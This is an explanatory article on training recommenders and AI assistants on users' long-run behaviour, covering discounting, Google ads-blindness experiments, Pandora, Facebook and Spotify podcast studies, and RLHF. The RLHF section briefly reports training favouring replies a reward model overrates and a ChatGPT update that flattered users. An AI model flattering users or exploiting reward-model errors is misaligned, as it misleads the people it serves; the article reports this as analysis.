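# Training recommender systems and AI assistants on their long-run effects on users

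## How a system can be trained on what its users do later

A recommender system is software that picks items (videos, songs, products, advertisements) to show each user. An AI assistant is a language model that answers users in conversation. Developers usually train both on the immediate response, which is what a user does or says right after one output, such as a click, a play, a purchase or a thumbs-up. These data are plentiful and arrive within seconds. But an output can also have long-run effects, which are changes in the user's later behaviour, beliefs, wants or welfare. The output that draws the most clicks today may drive users away by next month.

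Businesses took an interest in this well before the web. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, recall that the engineer Ronald Howard credited his 1960 invention of policy iteration to the question of how Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogues. Policy iteration is a standard method for planning many steps ahead. Such work grew into the field of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards that follow its choices, and the subject takes its vocabulary from that field.

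### Policies, rewards and horizons

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its output based on the information it has about the user. The reward is the number that designers assign to what happens next, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The horizon is how far ahead an output's consequences count in training. Training is myopic if only the immediate response counts.

Designers can cut the horizon off at a fixed point, but more often they let it fade. They multiply a reward that comes *t* steps later by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a click now. At γ = 0.4 it counts for about a ten-thousandth. The value function then gives the total discounted reward to expect from a given state *s* onwards, if the system keeps to a given policy:

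V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s

The value of training a system on what users do later depends on whether its current choice affects the situation it faces next. In a bandit problem, the system makes one choice, collects one reward and starts afresh, so there is no such effect. A Markov decision process includes this effect. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a recommender, the state might be the user's recent history, the action might be the item it displays, and the transition might be the user becoming a fan of the genre, getting bored or leaving the service.

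Myopic training treats the second sort of problem as if it were the first, because it counts the click and ignores the change in the user. Two items with equal click rates therefore get equal scores, even if half the people who click on one of them never come back.

### Two items, and the visits that follow

Suppose a site shows each visitor one item a day. Visitors click on item A with probability 0.30, and a visitor who has seen it returns the next day with probability 0.80. For item B, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.90. Visitors who don't return the next day never come back.

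A gets 50% more clicks per visit than B. But if the site shows the same item every day, the expected total for A is 0.30 × (1 + 0.80 + 0.80² + …) = 0.30/(1 − 0.80) = 1.5 clicks, while the total for B is 0.20/(1 − 0.90) = 2.0 clicks. B's total is higher because users who are shown B make ten visits on average, compared with five for users who are shown A.

The answer turns on the horizon, and it turns later than one might guess:

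| Days counted | Expected clicks, A | Expected clicks, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.76 |
| No limit | 1.50 | 2.00 |

A developer who looks ten days ahead still picks A. If the developer also discounts future rewards by a factor γ, on top of the return probabilities, B comes out ahead only when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Maystre and colleagues point to two earlier recommenders, built with reinforcement learning, whose designers set γ at 0.4 and 0.9. With either value, the system would choose A here. A system can therefore count future rewards and still look too few days ahead, or discount too heavily, to account for the users it is losing.

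Howard's policy iteration finds B without trying every possible plan. It starts from the greedy policy of always showing A, which has a value of 1.5 clicks. It then calculates the value of showing B once and going back to A afterwards, which is 0.20 + 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.55 clicks. This is higher, so the policy switches to B. Always showing B has a value of 2.0, while showing A once and then returning to B would bring only 0.30 + 0.80 × 2.0 = 1.9, so the procedure stops. The first improvement is only 0.05 clicks because one day's recommendation is a small part of a user's history. A difference of that size is very hard to detect in real data.

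*Returning is Believing* (2017) proves a more general version of the point for a recommender that learns while in use. It measures regret, the number of clicks lost compared with the best possible policy. If the learner ignores whether users return, regret grows in proportion to time, so the site keeps losing clicks at a steady rate however much data it gathers. A learner that models clicks and returns together can shrink the loss per round towards zero.

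### An early attempt at an online bookstore

*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) applied this reasoning at Mitos, an Israeli online bookstore with about 15,000 items on sale. The paper's motivating example is an electronics shop that can recommend either a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of a sale, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. The shop may do better by recommending the camera, because people who buy cameras go on to buy accessories.

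At Mitos, the state was the last books in a customer's cart, up to three, the action was a list of three recommendations, and the reward was the shop's profit. For each book, the model held two probabilities: that the customer would buy it if it was on the list, and that the customer would buy it if it wasn't. The difference matters because a shop gains nothing by recommending books people would buy anyway. The researchers first fitted the model to past purchases, because they reasoned that no shop would deploy a system that started with random recommendations. The site then updated the model every two or three weeks.

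In the live test, the site randomly assigned customers either to this system or to one that only predicted the next purchase. Excluding the first purchase in each session, profit per session was 28% higher with the planning system. When the researchers reshuffled customers between the two groups 10,000 times, 8% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the result is only suggestive. In a simulation based on the model they had learned from the site, the best policy earned 118.5 shekels and a greedy policy 116.1, a difference of 2%. Shani and colleagues concede that the simpler predictive model would do very well. Because the simulated gain is so much smaller than the measured one, chance may account for much of the measured gain. The system also had few later purchases to plan for, since the average customer put 1.97 items in the basket.

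### Why later outcomes are hard to use

Mitos had an easy version of the problem because the next purchase came within the same visit. Four difficulties recur when the outcome comes days or months later.

A developer who wants to know whether users still use the system after 60 days has to wait 60 days, and by then the catalogue, the users' interests and probably the model have changed.

They are also noisy, because people stop using an app for unrelated reasons, such as changing jobs or breaking their phone. Maystre and colleagues liken measuring the long-run effect of one recommendation to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifelong health. To detect a rise in next-day return from 80.0% to 80.1%, by the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about two and a half million users in each group. Mature platforms get effects of about this size. For example, *Long-term User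 Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.1% in weekly active users from one change at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform.

It is also hard to tell which output caused an outcome. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, names this as the first obstacle to training on return visits. For example, a user might save a recommended recipe on Monday, get a notification about it on Wednesday and open the app on Saturday. How much credit the recommendation deserves may depend on the notification, which another team's model sent.

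Finally, the logged data come from an older policy. If a site has only shown item A, its logs contain nothing about how many people return after seeing B. Even if the old policy sometimes showed B, what users did afterwards also reflects everything else that policy showed them. The standard precaution is to choose some items at random. Mitos always gave the top slot to the book with the highest estimated value, but chose books for the other two slots partly at random, so that it kept learning about books it would otherwise have neglected.

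Researchers have found four main ways around these difficulties. Long experiments keep groups of users on different policies for weeks or months and measure the outcomes. Surrogates are early signals used in place of a later outcome they help predict, as drug trials use blood pressure in place of heart attacks. User-response models, learned from data, predict how users will react to outputs, so developers can train a policy against the model before trying it on people. Lookahead scores an output by predicting or simulating what follows it.

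These methods can be combined. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a learner that updates its forecast of a delayed outcome as partial observations come in, so that it can act before the outcome is complete. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a recommendation model that already predicted immediate reactions as a simulated user, and trains a new policy on whole simulated sessions. In a live test on a video platform, the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. However, the training counted only what happened before the user left the app. The reward was also the old model's prediction, which keeps the new policy close to familiar behaviour and passes on the old model's errors.

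### Testing a change on live users

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current system or a changed one and compares the two groups. Because only chance decides who gets which system, any difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Shani and colleagues could not run such a test at Mitos because the owner refused to let them withhold recommendations from a random half of customers. Instead, they switched the recommender off for all customers for a week. Profit per session was 17% lower that week than the next, when recommendations were back, but they could not rule out a seasonal effect.

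Even in a randomised experiment, researchers must decide how long to measure the effects and which users to examine. Wang and colleagues penalised items that people opened and left within one second, using the same threshold for everybody, and overall figures for the home feed improved. Longer measurement then showed that retention (whether, how often or how soon users come back) was falling among less active users. The change would have passed a short test that looked only at averages. A brief look turned out to mean something different for the less active users, so the researchers lowered their threshold to half a second. In the month-long test that followed, the numbers of daily and weekly users trended upwards among both more and less active users.

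### How assistants learn from ratings

Conversations have no obvious equivalent of a click, so developers of AI assistants mostly obtain rewards by asking people to judge replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the rating a person would give a reply. If one reply scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. Finally, the researchers adjusted the assistant so that its replies earned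 higher scores.

They made that adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes high-scoring replies more likely while limiting how much any one update can change the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

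The InstructGPT paper describes its training set-up as a "bandit environment". The model receives a prompt and gives a reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The score does not depend on what the user later does with the reply. The raters were not the people who had written the prompts, and the paper acknowledges that the two groups might want different things. For a while, the researchers also asked raters to judge whether a reply was potentially harmful, but they stopped because raters could not see what came of a reply and had to speculate too much about how people would use it.

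Both ratings and surrogates are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This happens because a measure usually tracks the goal only under the conditions in which someone checked it. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues found that people return sooner after long sessions than after short ones, but they note that this finding is observational, not causal. Perhaps enthusiastic users simply have longer sessions and also return sooner. If so, a system that lengthened sessions by making things hard to find would not bring people back any sooner.

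Training with a reward model opens a similar gap, because the harder the training pushes towards high scores, the more it favours replies that the reward model overrates. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model being trained drifted from its starting point. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the scores, but it does not correct them. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the rewards for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, the resulting model flattered people.

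### Later behaviour, later approval and welfare

Designers who train a system on longer-run outcomes still have to choose which outcomes to measure. What users do later, what they later say they are glad of, and what is good for them are different things, and a system can improve one while damaging another.

Later behaviour, such as return visits, purchases, hours of listening and cancelled subscriptions, is the easiest outcome to record. It is also what companies are paid for. Shani and colleagues say that their system maximises the site's profits. Ben Ayed and colleagues write of "user satisfaction" but measure how many videos people watch and how long their sessions run. Such measures can fail to show whether a system was good for its users. A man who opens a video app every night may wish each morning that he had gone to bed. If an assistant completely answers a woman's tax question,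 she has no reason to come back the next day, and a retention measure would count her as a loss.

Later approval is measured by asking people for their judgment after the consequences have occurred. This captures the tired man's regret and the woman's satisfaction, but it depends on what people know and what they have come to want. An investor who never sees what the alternative would have earned may stay grateful for years for advice that cost him money. If a system has changed its users' tastes, they may sincerely approve of a result that would have appalled their earlier selves. Researchers call such a change a preference shift, and when it happens, it is not obvious whose approval should count.

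Welfare is how well a person's life goes, whether or not they notice or say so. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and system logs don't record it. Researchers who study it measure something narrower, such as loneliness, debt or the accuracy of a belief, and then have to argue that this measure matters. In the two-item example, item B earns more clicks over a user's lifetime because people keep coming back after seeing it. Its click count would be the same whether they came back because B was useful or because it had made them anxious.

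## Google search ads and the users who learned to ignore them

Google sells text ads alongside its search results, and advertisers pay when somebody clicks. If Google adds more ads to a page, or lets in worse ones, revenue goes up the same day. But people who keep seeing useless ads stop looking at them and click less over the following months. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness. They call the opposite effect, in which people who keep seeing good ads become more likely to click, ads sightedness. All three worked in Google's search ads group, so they could run experiments on live users for months and act on the results.

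### Measuring what users have learned

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a shorter account of the work, explains why running an A/B test for longer was not enough to catch a slow effect. Suppose version B shows more ads than version A, and B's users click 10% more often than A's in the first week but only 7% more often in the twelfth. B's users may have learned to skip ads, or the gap may have narrowed because Christmas arrived or another team changed the software that matches ads to searches. The direct effect of showing different ads is often much larger than the learned effect, so a small drift in the direct effect can hide the learned one. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift statistically.

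They changed the design of the experiment instead. First, both groups get version A for a while, to check that they behave alike. Then one group stays on A and the other gets B, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups get A. Any difference in clicking that remains in this last stage, the post-period, must come from what the groups went through before. If the group that had A all along clicks on 10.0% of the ads it sees, and the group coming back from B clicks on 9.3%, then three months of B have cut people's willingness to click by 7%.

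This only works if the groups contain the same people throughout, and anyone who gave up on Google during the three months is missing from the later measurement. What users learned also has to last long enough to measure. Users who return to A may start to unlearn it, in which case a long post-period will understate the effect. Because the researchers randomise users, they can't learn how advertisers would respond if Google launched B for everybody.

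### Following the learning from day to day

A post-period gives no results for months, so the researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first to measure the learning earlier. Each day they drew a fresh random set of users from a large pool and gave them B for that day only. The pool gets A nearly all the time, so these people have the habits of A users. They were compared with the people who had been on B since the start. Both groups see B on the same day, so Christmas and software updates affect them equally, and the difference between them again reflects past exposure.

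Google recognises a browser by its cookie, a small file that a website stores there, and the team called this the cookie cookie-day method. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, set out the estimate, which in words is:

δ(t) = clicking on day t by users who have had B since day 0 − clicking on day t by users who are new to B

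Researchers then fit a curve to the daily estimates:

δ(t) ≈ γ + αe^(−βt)

Here γ is the level at which the learned effect settles, and β determines how quickly the effect approaches that level. Since users have learned nothing on day 0, α should equal −γ, and the curve becomes γ(1 − e^(−βt)).

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. Some groups of users became less willing to click and others more willing, depending on the quality of the ads they saw. Exponential curves of this kind fit all ten changes reasonably well with a single learning rate, β. If β is already known, researchers can estimate where the effect will settle from a measurement taken partway through an experiment.

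The method assumes that one day of B teaches people almost nothing, so the pool has to be large enough that each person rarely sees B. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) adapted the design for LinkedIn, using a pool of about 50 million members and giving them the test version with a probability of 0.42%. It is also somewhat unclear what people have learned, because someone who sees B for the first time may click out of surprise at an unfamiliar page, and the method counts the fading of that surprise as learning too.

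In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Microsoft researchers proposed an alternative that needs no daily re-randomisation. They take an ordinary A/B test and subtract the gap between the groups on the first day from the gap on a later day, a technique called difference-in-differences. But this method counts every change in the gap as a change in the users, so it relies on the direct effect of B staying constant, and the Google team had found that they could not count on that.

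### When cookies disappear

Both of Google's designs depend on recognising the same person for months. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new user, so the site assigns them again, possibly to a different group. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* calls the resulting mixture polluted data. Suppose that by the end of the treatment, 30% of the cookies in group B are new and belong to people who were in group A until then. A true fall of 7% in clicking would then appear as a fall of 4.9%.

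Researchers can avoid this by counting only cookies that existed at the start. But that limits the study to people who rarely clear their cookies, who may react to ads differently from everyone else. The two groups are also no longer comparable if B prompts people to clear cookies or stop visiting. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, covers cookie stability and survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who remain.

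The Google team often heard the objection that their learned effects might be artefacts of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that ad quality reliably predicts the size of the effect, and that there is no reason it should predict an artefact of cookies. They also checked comparisons in which no effect should appear, and found that the effect varied sensibly with the strength of the treatment. These findings make it unlikely that cookies created the effect, but they are weaker evidence about its size, because a diluted effect would track ad quality just as well.

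### From three-month studies to a launch rule

Google could not run a three-month study for every change to its ads, so Hohnhold and colleagues used the studies they had to fit a model that predicts the learned effect from measurements available in a short test. Such measurements are called surrogates, and Spotify later used them for listening habits. The researchers also found that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. They judged an ad's quality by its relevance and by the quality of its landing page, the page that opens after a click.

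Each long study supplied a single data point, so Google had very little data for fitting a model, despite its billions of searches. A model with many inputs can fit a few points perfectly and still predict badly. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which means fitting the model on some of the data and testing it on the rest. But if two versions of nearly the same experiment are split between those sets, the model will seem more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues advise keeping related studies together and choosing models simple enough to interpret. Their models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but they found changes to the look of the page much harder to model. A fainter ad label, for example, might raise clicks because people mistake ads for search results, even though the quality of the ads hasn't changed.

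The team included the predictions in its overall evaluation criterion, the measure a company uses to decide whether an experiment has succeeded. Suppose a change raises revenue per query by 5% in a short test, and the model predicts that users will learn to click on ads 7% less. If nothing else changes, long-run revenue falls by about 2.3%, since 1.05 × 0.93 = 0.977. The company breaks even only if learned clicking falls by no more than 4.8%. If lost cookies had diluted the measured fall to 4.9%, as in the example above, the predicted revenue loss would have been only about 0.1%.

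How soon the loss appears depends on how fast people learn. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the fall in clicking follows 7% × (1 − e^(−t/40)), with t in days:

| Day | Learned fall in clicking | Revenue compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 | 2.1% | +2.8% |
| 30 | 3.7% | +1.1% |
| 60 | 5.4% | −0.7% |
| 90 | 6.3% | −1.6% |
| Long run | 7.0% | −2.3% |

This change would easily pass a two-week test. Daily revenue drops below its old level around day 46, but until about day 119, total revenue since launch stays above what the old version would have earned, so the change would still look good to a manager with a quarterly target.

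Google acted on the research in at least two ways. In 2011 it changed the auction that selects and orders ads so that the ranking accounted for the long-term effect of showing an ad and gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues describe the results as good for both users and the business.

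Their published evidence on the mobile cut is thinner than one would like. The essayist Gwern examines it in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017, since extended), starting from the formula that the Google team used for revenue:

revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × price per click

Google introduced one of the reductions over ten weeks, to another 10% of traffic each week. Users in the earlier groups therefore saw fewer ads for longer, and comparing the groups showed how clicking changed with longer exposure to the reduction. Gwern reads the paper's graph as showing that clicks per ad rose by at most 20%, including the immediate jump from showing better ads. Halving the ads and raising clicks per ad by 20% would leave 0.5 × 1.2 = 60% of the original clicks. Gwern infers that people must have searched much more, perhaps by 50–70%.

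That inference is shaky. The 20% comes from one launch, while the 50% cut came from a series of launches. Gwern also assumes a constant price per click, although advertisers competing for fewer places might well bid more. The Google team had only estimated that long-run revenue would rise. In their search experiments, they detected no significant learned effect on the first two terms of the formula, the number of users and the number of tasks each user brings to the site.

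### Ad load at other companies

Google's interests and its users' interests coincided partly because Google earns money when users click on ads. People who dislike the ads stop clicking, so a bad experience lowers revenue. But revenue is only an indirect measure of harm to users, because when someone learns to skip the ads, Google bears most of the loss and the user may be hardly worse off.

Listeners can't skim past an audio ad as readers can skim past a line of text, but annoyed listeners can listen less or leave the service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2024) describes an experiment that assigned almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service, to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Sensitivity to the ads was three times as high as a month-long experiment would have suggested. In results that Gwern quotes from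 the study, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Around 41% of that reduction came from people who had stopped listening by the final month, 41% from people listening on fewer days, and 18% from people listening for less time on the days they still listened.

At Pandora, then, users responded largely through the terms that had not changed at Google. Simionato and colleagues argue that the cookie-day method can mislead in such cases because it compares clicks among users who are still active. They propose adding up the clicks expected from each user until that user leaves, and comparing the totals. To test this, they took 14 days of click data from 41,768 users and added an artificial treatment that raised clicks at first but drove users away. The short-term estimate was an increase of 0.32, the long-term effect per active user was 0.02, and the change in remaining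 lifetime value was −0.70. Because they added the departures themselves, the simulation shows how the error arises but doesn't measure how often it happens.

LinkedIn found milder effects. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three items to nine, with six as the normal setting. Over about three months, denser ads lowered click rates and reduced activity in the feed, but most of the drop was immediate, and the part due to users learning was much smaller. Less active members changed the most over the long term. They contribute little to total activity, which showed no measurable long-term effect, but the number of people using the feed did change over time. Most of the long-term effects were still developing when the researchers reported them, so three months was too short to measure their final size.

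A company can also lose users without losing revenue. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company removed results from press publications for 1% of its users in eight EU countries for two and a half months. The number of daily users fell by 0.8%, but search ad revenue did not change. Google had a stake in finding that news earns it little, since the experiment concerned publications with rights under EU copyright law. Still, its explanation is plausible: people went elsewhere for news and kept using Google for the commercial searches that attract advertisers. A launch rule based on revenue would not detect this loss of users.

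Users can also prefer more advertising. Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of its 3.3 million participants. Their usage suggested that they preferred the version with more prominent ads. One possible reason, according to Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, is that the ads brought up new sites that the ordinary results had missed. Search engines rank a site partly by how many others link to it, which puts new sites at a disadvantage. This fits Google's finding that people respond to the quality of ads, and it suggests that the mobile cut doesn't prove fewer ads are always better.

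### The Facebook users without ads

A long-term holdout group is a random set of users from whom a company withholds changes for years so that it can measure the combined effect of those changes. Facebook has shown almost no ads to 0.5% of its users since 2013. It assigns people to this group when they sign up and does not tell them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to measure how much ads reduce the value of the service to its users.

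In 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from the holdout group and some with ordinary accounts. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Respondents knew that the researchers might hold them to their answer and pay them, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The median person without ads wanted $31.95, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more. The gap was not clearly wider among people who had been on Facebook longest, although one might expect it to be if irritation built up over the years.

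People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the valuations show no clear loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people away from the site, and they consider time spent a poor measure of how well off users are. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that users are less sensitive to ads than to paying money, which would help explain why so many platforms rely on advertising.

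The Facebook study is consistent with Google's, because Hohnhold and colleagues measured willingness to click on ads, and people can ignore every ad on a site they value as much as ever. As a measure of welfare, the Facebook study has weaknesses. Five of its seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research, and it appeared as a working paper without peer review. The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, although Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their slides that people in the two samples had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads had not driven away many more people from one group than from the other. The valuations also may not capture what people gained or lost by buying the advertised products. And when ads are removed from one person's feed, that person's friends still see ads. If the ads make those friends post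 less, both groups are worse off, and comparing the groups cannot detect that loss.

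## Spotify's podcast recommendations and listening habits

At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues put a forecast of later behaviour into the rule that picks each recommendation, whereas Google's researchers used early measurements to decide whether to launch a change. A podcast show can release episodes for years, so one good recommendation may bring a listener back dozens of times. Spotify's older system ranked shows by the chance that the user would start listening straight away, but people often don't keep listening to the shows they are most likely to try.

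### Why the full value function is too hard to learn

The standard reinforcement learning tool for this problem is the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the system recommends item *a* to a user in state *s* now and the current policy makes every other choice, today and afterwards. In the two-item example, the Q-value of showing B once and then going back to A was 1.55 clicks. Picking the item with the highest Q-value for each user is one round of Howard's policy iteration.

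Maystre and colleagues set out to improve one slot at a time, such as the banner on the app's home screen, and left all other recommendations to the existing policy. A single banner has a tiny effect on a person's total listening over two months. To show this, they took data from a live test of two banner policies that they knew had quite different long-run results, and tried to detect the difference in users' total podcast listening over the next 60 days, but a sample of 2,560,000 was not enough. The error in this estimate was more than 350 times that of the method they eventually adopted. Because error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, matching that method's precision would take more than 120,000 times as much data.

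### A score built on habits

The researchers got around this by assuming that a recommendation matters in the long run mainly because it can start a lasting habit of listening to the show. They therefore ignored the user's other listening and counted one point for each day the user played that show.

Suppose the user will play the show today with probability p₁ if the system recommends it and p₀ if it doesn't. Let V₁ be the number of later days on which the user can be expected to play it after listening today, and V₀ the number after not listening today. With the recommendation, the show brings an expected p₁(1 + V₁) + (1 − p₁)V₀ listening days. Without it, the total is p₀(1 + V₁) + (1 − p₀)V₀. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the recommendation:

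value = (p₁ − p₀) × (1 + V₁ − V₀)

The left-hand bracket is how much the recommendation raises the chance that the user listens today. The right-hand bracket is how many days of listening the user adds by listening today, including today.

The formula gets simpler for shows the user has never played. Spotify's catalogue is so large that people seldom come across any particular show by themselves. When the company picked shows for a group of users but withheld the recommendations, these users were about ten times less likely to discover the shows than users who saw them. The researchers therefore set p₀ and V₀ to zero, which leaves:

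score = chance of a first listen × (1 + predicted later listening days)

They call the two factors clickiness and stickiness. Suppose show A has a 10% chance of a first listen, and a listener who tries it will play it on a total of 2 days. Show B has a 4% chance, but a listener who tries it will play it on 8 days. The old system recommends A. The new score is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 days for A and 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 days for B. The new system therefore recommends B, even though 96% of the people who see it won't try it.

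Spotify already had a good model of clickiness, so only the stickiness model was new. Spotify describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers learned from what the user plays. For each show, the researchers found people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier and counted the days each of them came back during the following 59. They then fitted a list of numbers for each show so that multiplying the user's and show's lists entry by entry and adding up the products predicted the count. A show that suits commuters who like politics can therefore get a high prediction for them and a low one for everybody else.

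They chose 60 days because it is long enough for a habit to show but short enough to measure in an experiment. It is also much longer than the horizon of most recommenders. The same effective horizon would require a discount factor of 59/60, or about 0.98, compared with 0.4 and 0.9 in the earlier systems.

For shows the user already knows, all four quantities in the full formula matter. Someone who plays the same news show every morning might have p₁ = 0.95 and p₀ = 0.94, so recommending it would have almost no effect, but a system that ranked shows by p₁ alone would put it at the top. In past data on three shows, Maystre and colleagues found that recommendations often had the largest predicted effect on people who had been listening less. They had not tested this part of the method on live users.

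### What the assumptions leave out

The short formula rests on several simplifications, and each one removes something that could matter:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The total reward is the sum of separate rewards for each show | Benefits or costs that depend on the mix of shows |
| Recommending one show doesn't change future listening to any other | Listening displaced from other shows, new interest in similar shows, annoyance that makes the user close the app |
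| Once it is known whether the user listened today, it doesn't matter whether a recommendation prompted it | People who search for a show may be keener than people who tap a banner |
| Only whether the user listened that day counts | The difference between three minutes and three hours |
| The user's tastes, current context and history with the show are enough for prediction | Anything else in the user's past, such as having just given up a similar show |
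| Users leave Spotify at a fixed rate, whatever it recommends | Recommendations that drive people away or keep them |

Displaced listening could easily reverse a decision. Suppose that show A's listening is all extra, but on 5 of the 8 days when someone plays show B, they would otherwise have played another podcast. B then adds only 3 days per new listener, or 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 days per recommendation. That is less than A's 0.20, but the formula still ranks B higher because it counts all 8 days.

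Assuming a fixed leaving rate is also a large omission, because it rules out the kind of advantage that item B had in the two-item example. Spotify's method finds shows that people return to. Those shows may also keep people on Spotify, but the method doesn't optimize for that directly.

### Two live tests

Maystre and colleagues first tested the score on the home-screen banner in twelve countries or regions. In each one, editors had picked between 3 and 74 shows exclusive to Spotify. Over one week, each user saw one recommendation, and the researchers then followed that user's listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, the old policy and the three new variants would all have picked the same show, so the results cover the other 63%.

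Fewer people tried the shows that the new policy recommended. But over the 60 days, users under the new policy listened to the recommended show for 81% more minutes and on 32% more days than users under the old one. The median among listeners also rose by more than 80%, so the gain was widely spread and not just the result of a few heavy listeners.

The researchers also used the banner test to check one of the assumptions directly. They had trained the stickiness model on people who found shows anywhere in the app, including through search, and then applied it to people who found them through a banner. The model's predictions matched the outcomes almost exactly, whereas it would have predicted too much listening if the people who searched had been much keener.

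These figures cover only the recommended show, so they don't measure whether people listened less to other podcasts. The second test measured total podcast listening. For nine weeks, the researchers changed the order of a row of recommendations called "Shows you might like", which drew on tens of thousands of shows. In the eighth week, people who got the new order listened to podcasts for 1.7% more minutes in total than people who got the old one. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%. The number of people who made at least one lasting discovery, defined as playing a new show on three or more days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%.

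The 1.7% increase is much smaller than the 81% increase mostly because it is measured against every podcast a person plays. It is still large for one row on one screen. Since total podcast listening rose, the new shows cannot have only replaced other podcasts, though they may have replaced some, and people may have listened to less music. The difference between the groups took weeks to build up, so a short test would have understated it.

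Maystre and colleagues describe their goal as "long-term user satisfaction", but all these outcomes are amounts of listening.

### New shows and the 60-day wait

The stickiness model uses data from people who discovered a show at least 60 days ago, so it can't estimate the stickiness of a show that came out last week. Spotify's system gave all such shows the same default stickiness, although shows differ widely. In one sample of new releases, listeners returned on fewer than 2.6 of the next 59 days on average for a quarter of the shows, and on more than 4.6 for another quarter.

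A company could use a quick proxy, such as whether people return to the show the day after discovering it, or wait two months for the real outcome. The two papers called *Impatient Bandits* offer an alternative. The 2023 paper starts from the observation that a 60-day outcome unfolds gradually. After ten days, Spotify already has ten days of data, which give some indication of the rest.

The researchers turn the hints into a forecast with a Bayesian filter, which starts from a prior forecast and revises it with each new observation. To build the prior, they use listening records from shows released earlier to estimate the average number of people who come back on each of the 59 days, and how much this pattern varies between shows and between listeners to the same show. They also estimate how the results for different days are correlated. If past shows that did unusually well in their first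 week also tended to do well in their seventh, a strong first week should raise the forecast for the seventh.

Each revision has the same form:

new forecast = old forecast + weight × (early listening observed − early listening expected)

The weight is larger when early listening has been a good guide to later listening, and smaller when the data come from only a few people. Suppose that listeners to past shows came back on 1.0 of the first 7 days and 4.0 of the first 59, on average. Between shows, these averages had standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Individual listeners to the same show varied in their first week with a standard deviation of 1.5. A new show does better than usual, and its first listeners come back on 1.6 of the first 7 days. The forecast for all 59 days then depends on how many listeners there were:

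| Listeners observed for a week | Forecast days | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.9 |

Ten enthusiastic listeners might be a fluke, so the forecast changes only a little. A thousand enthusiastic listeners are unlikely to be a fluke, so they change it more. But a good first week doesn't guarantee a good second month, so even a million listeners could not bring the forecast's standard deviation below 0.9, and only more days of data can reduce it further.

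At Spotify, with enough listeners, the first eight days of listening data explained half of the variation between shows in average 60-day listening, and the first month explained 95%.

### Acting on the forecast

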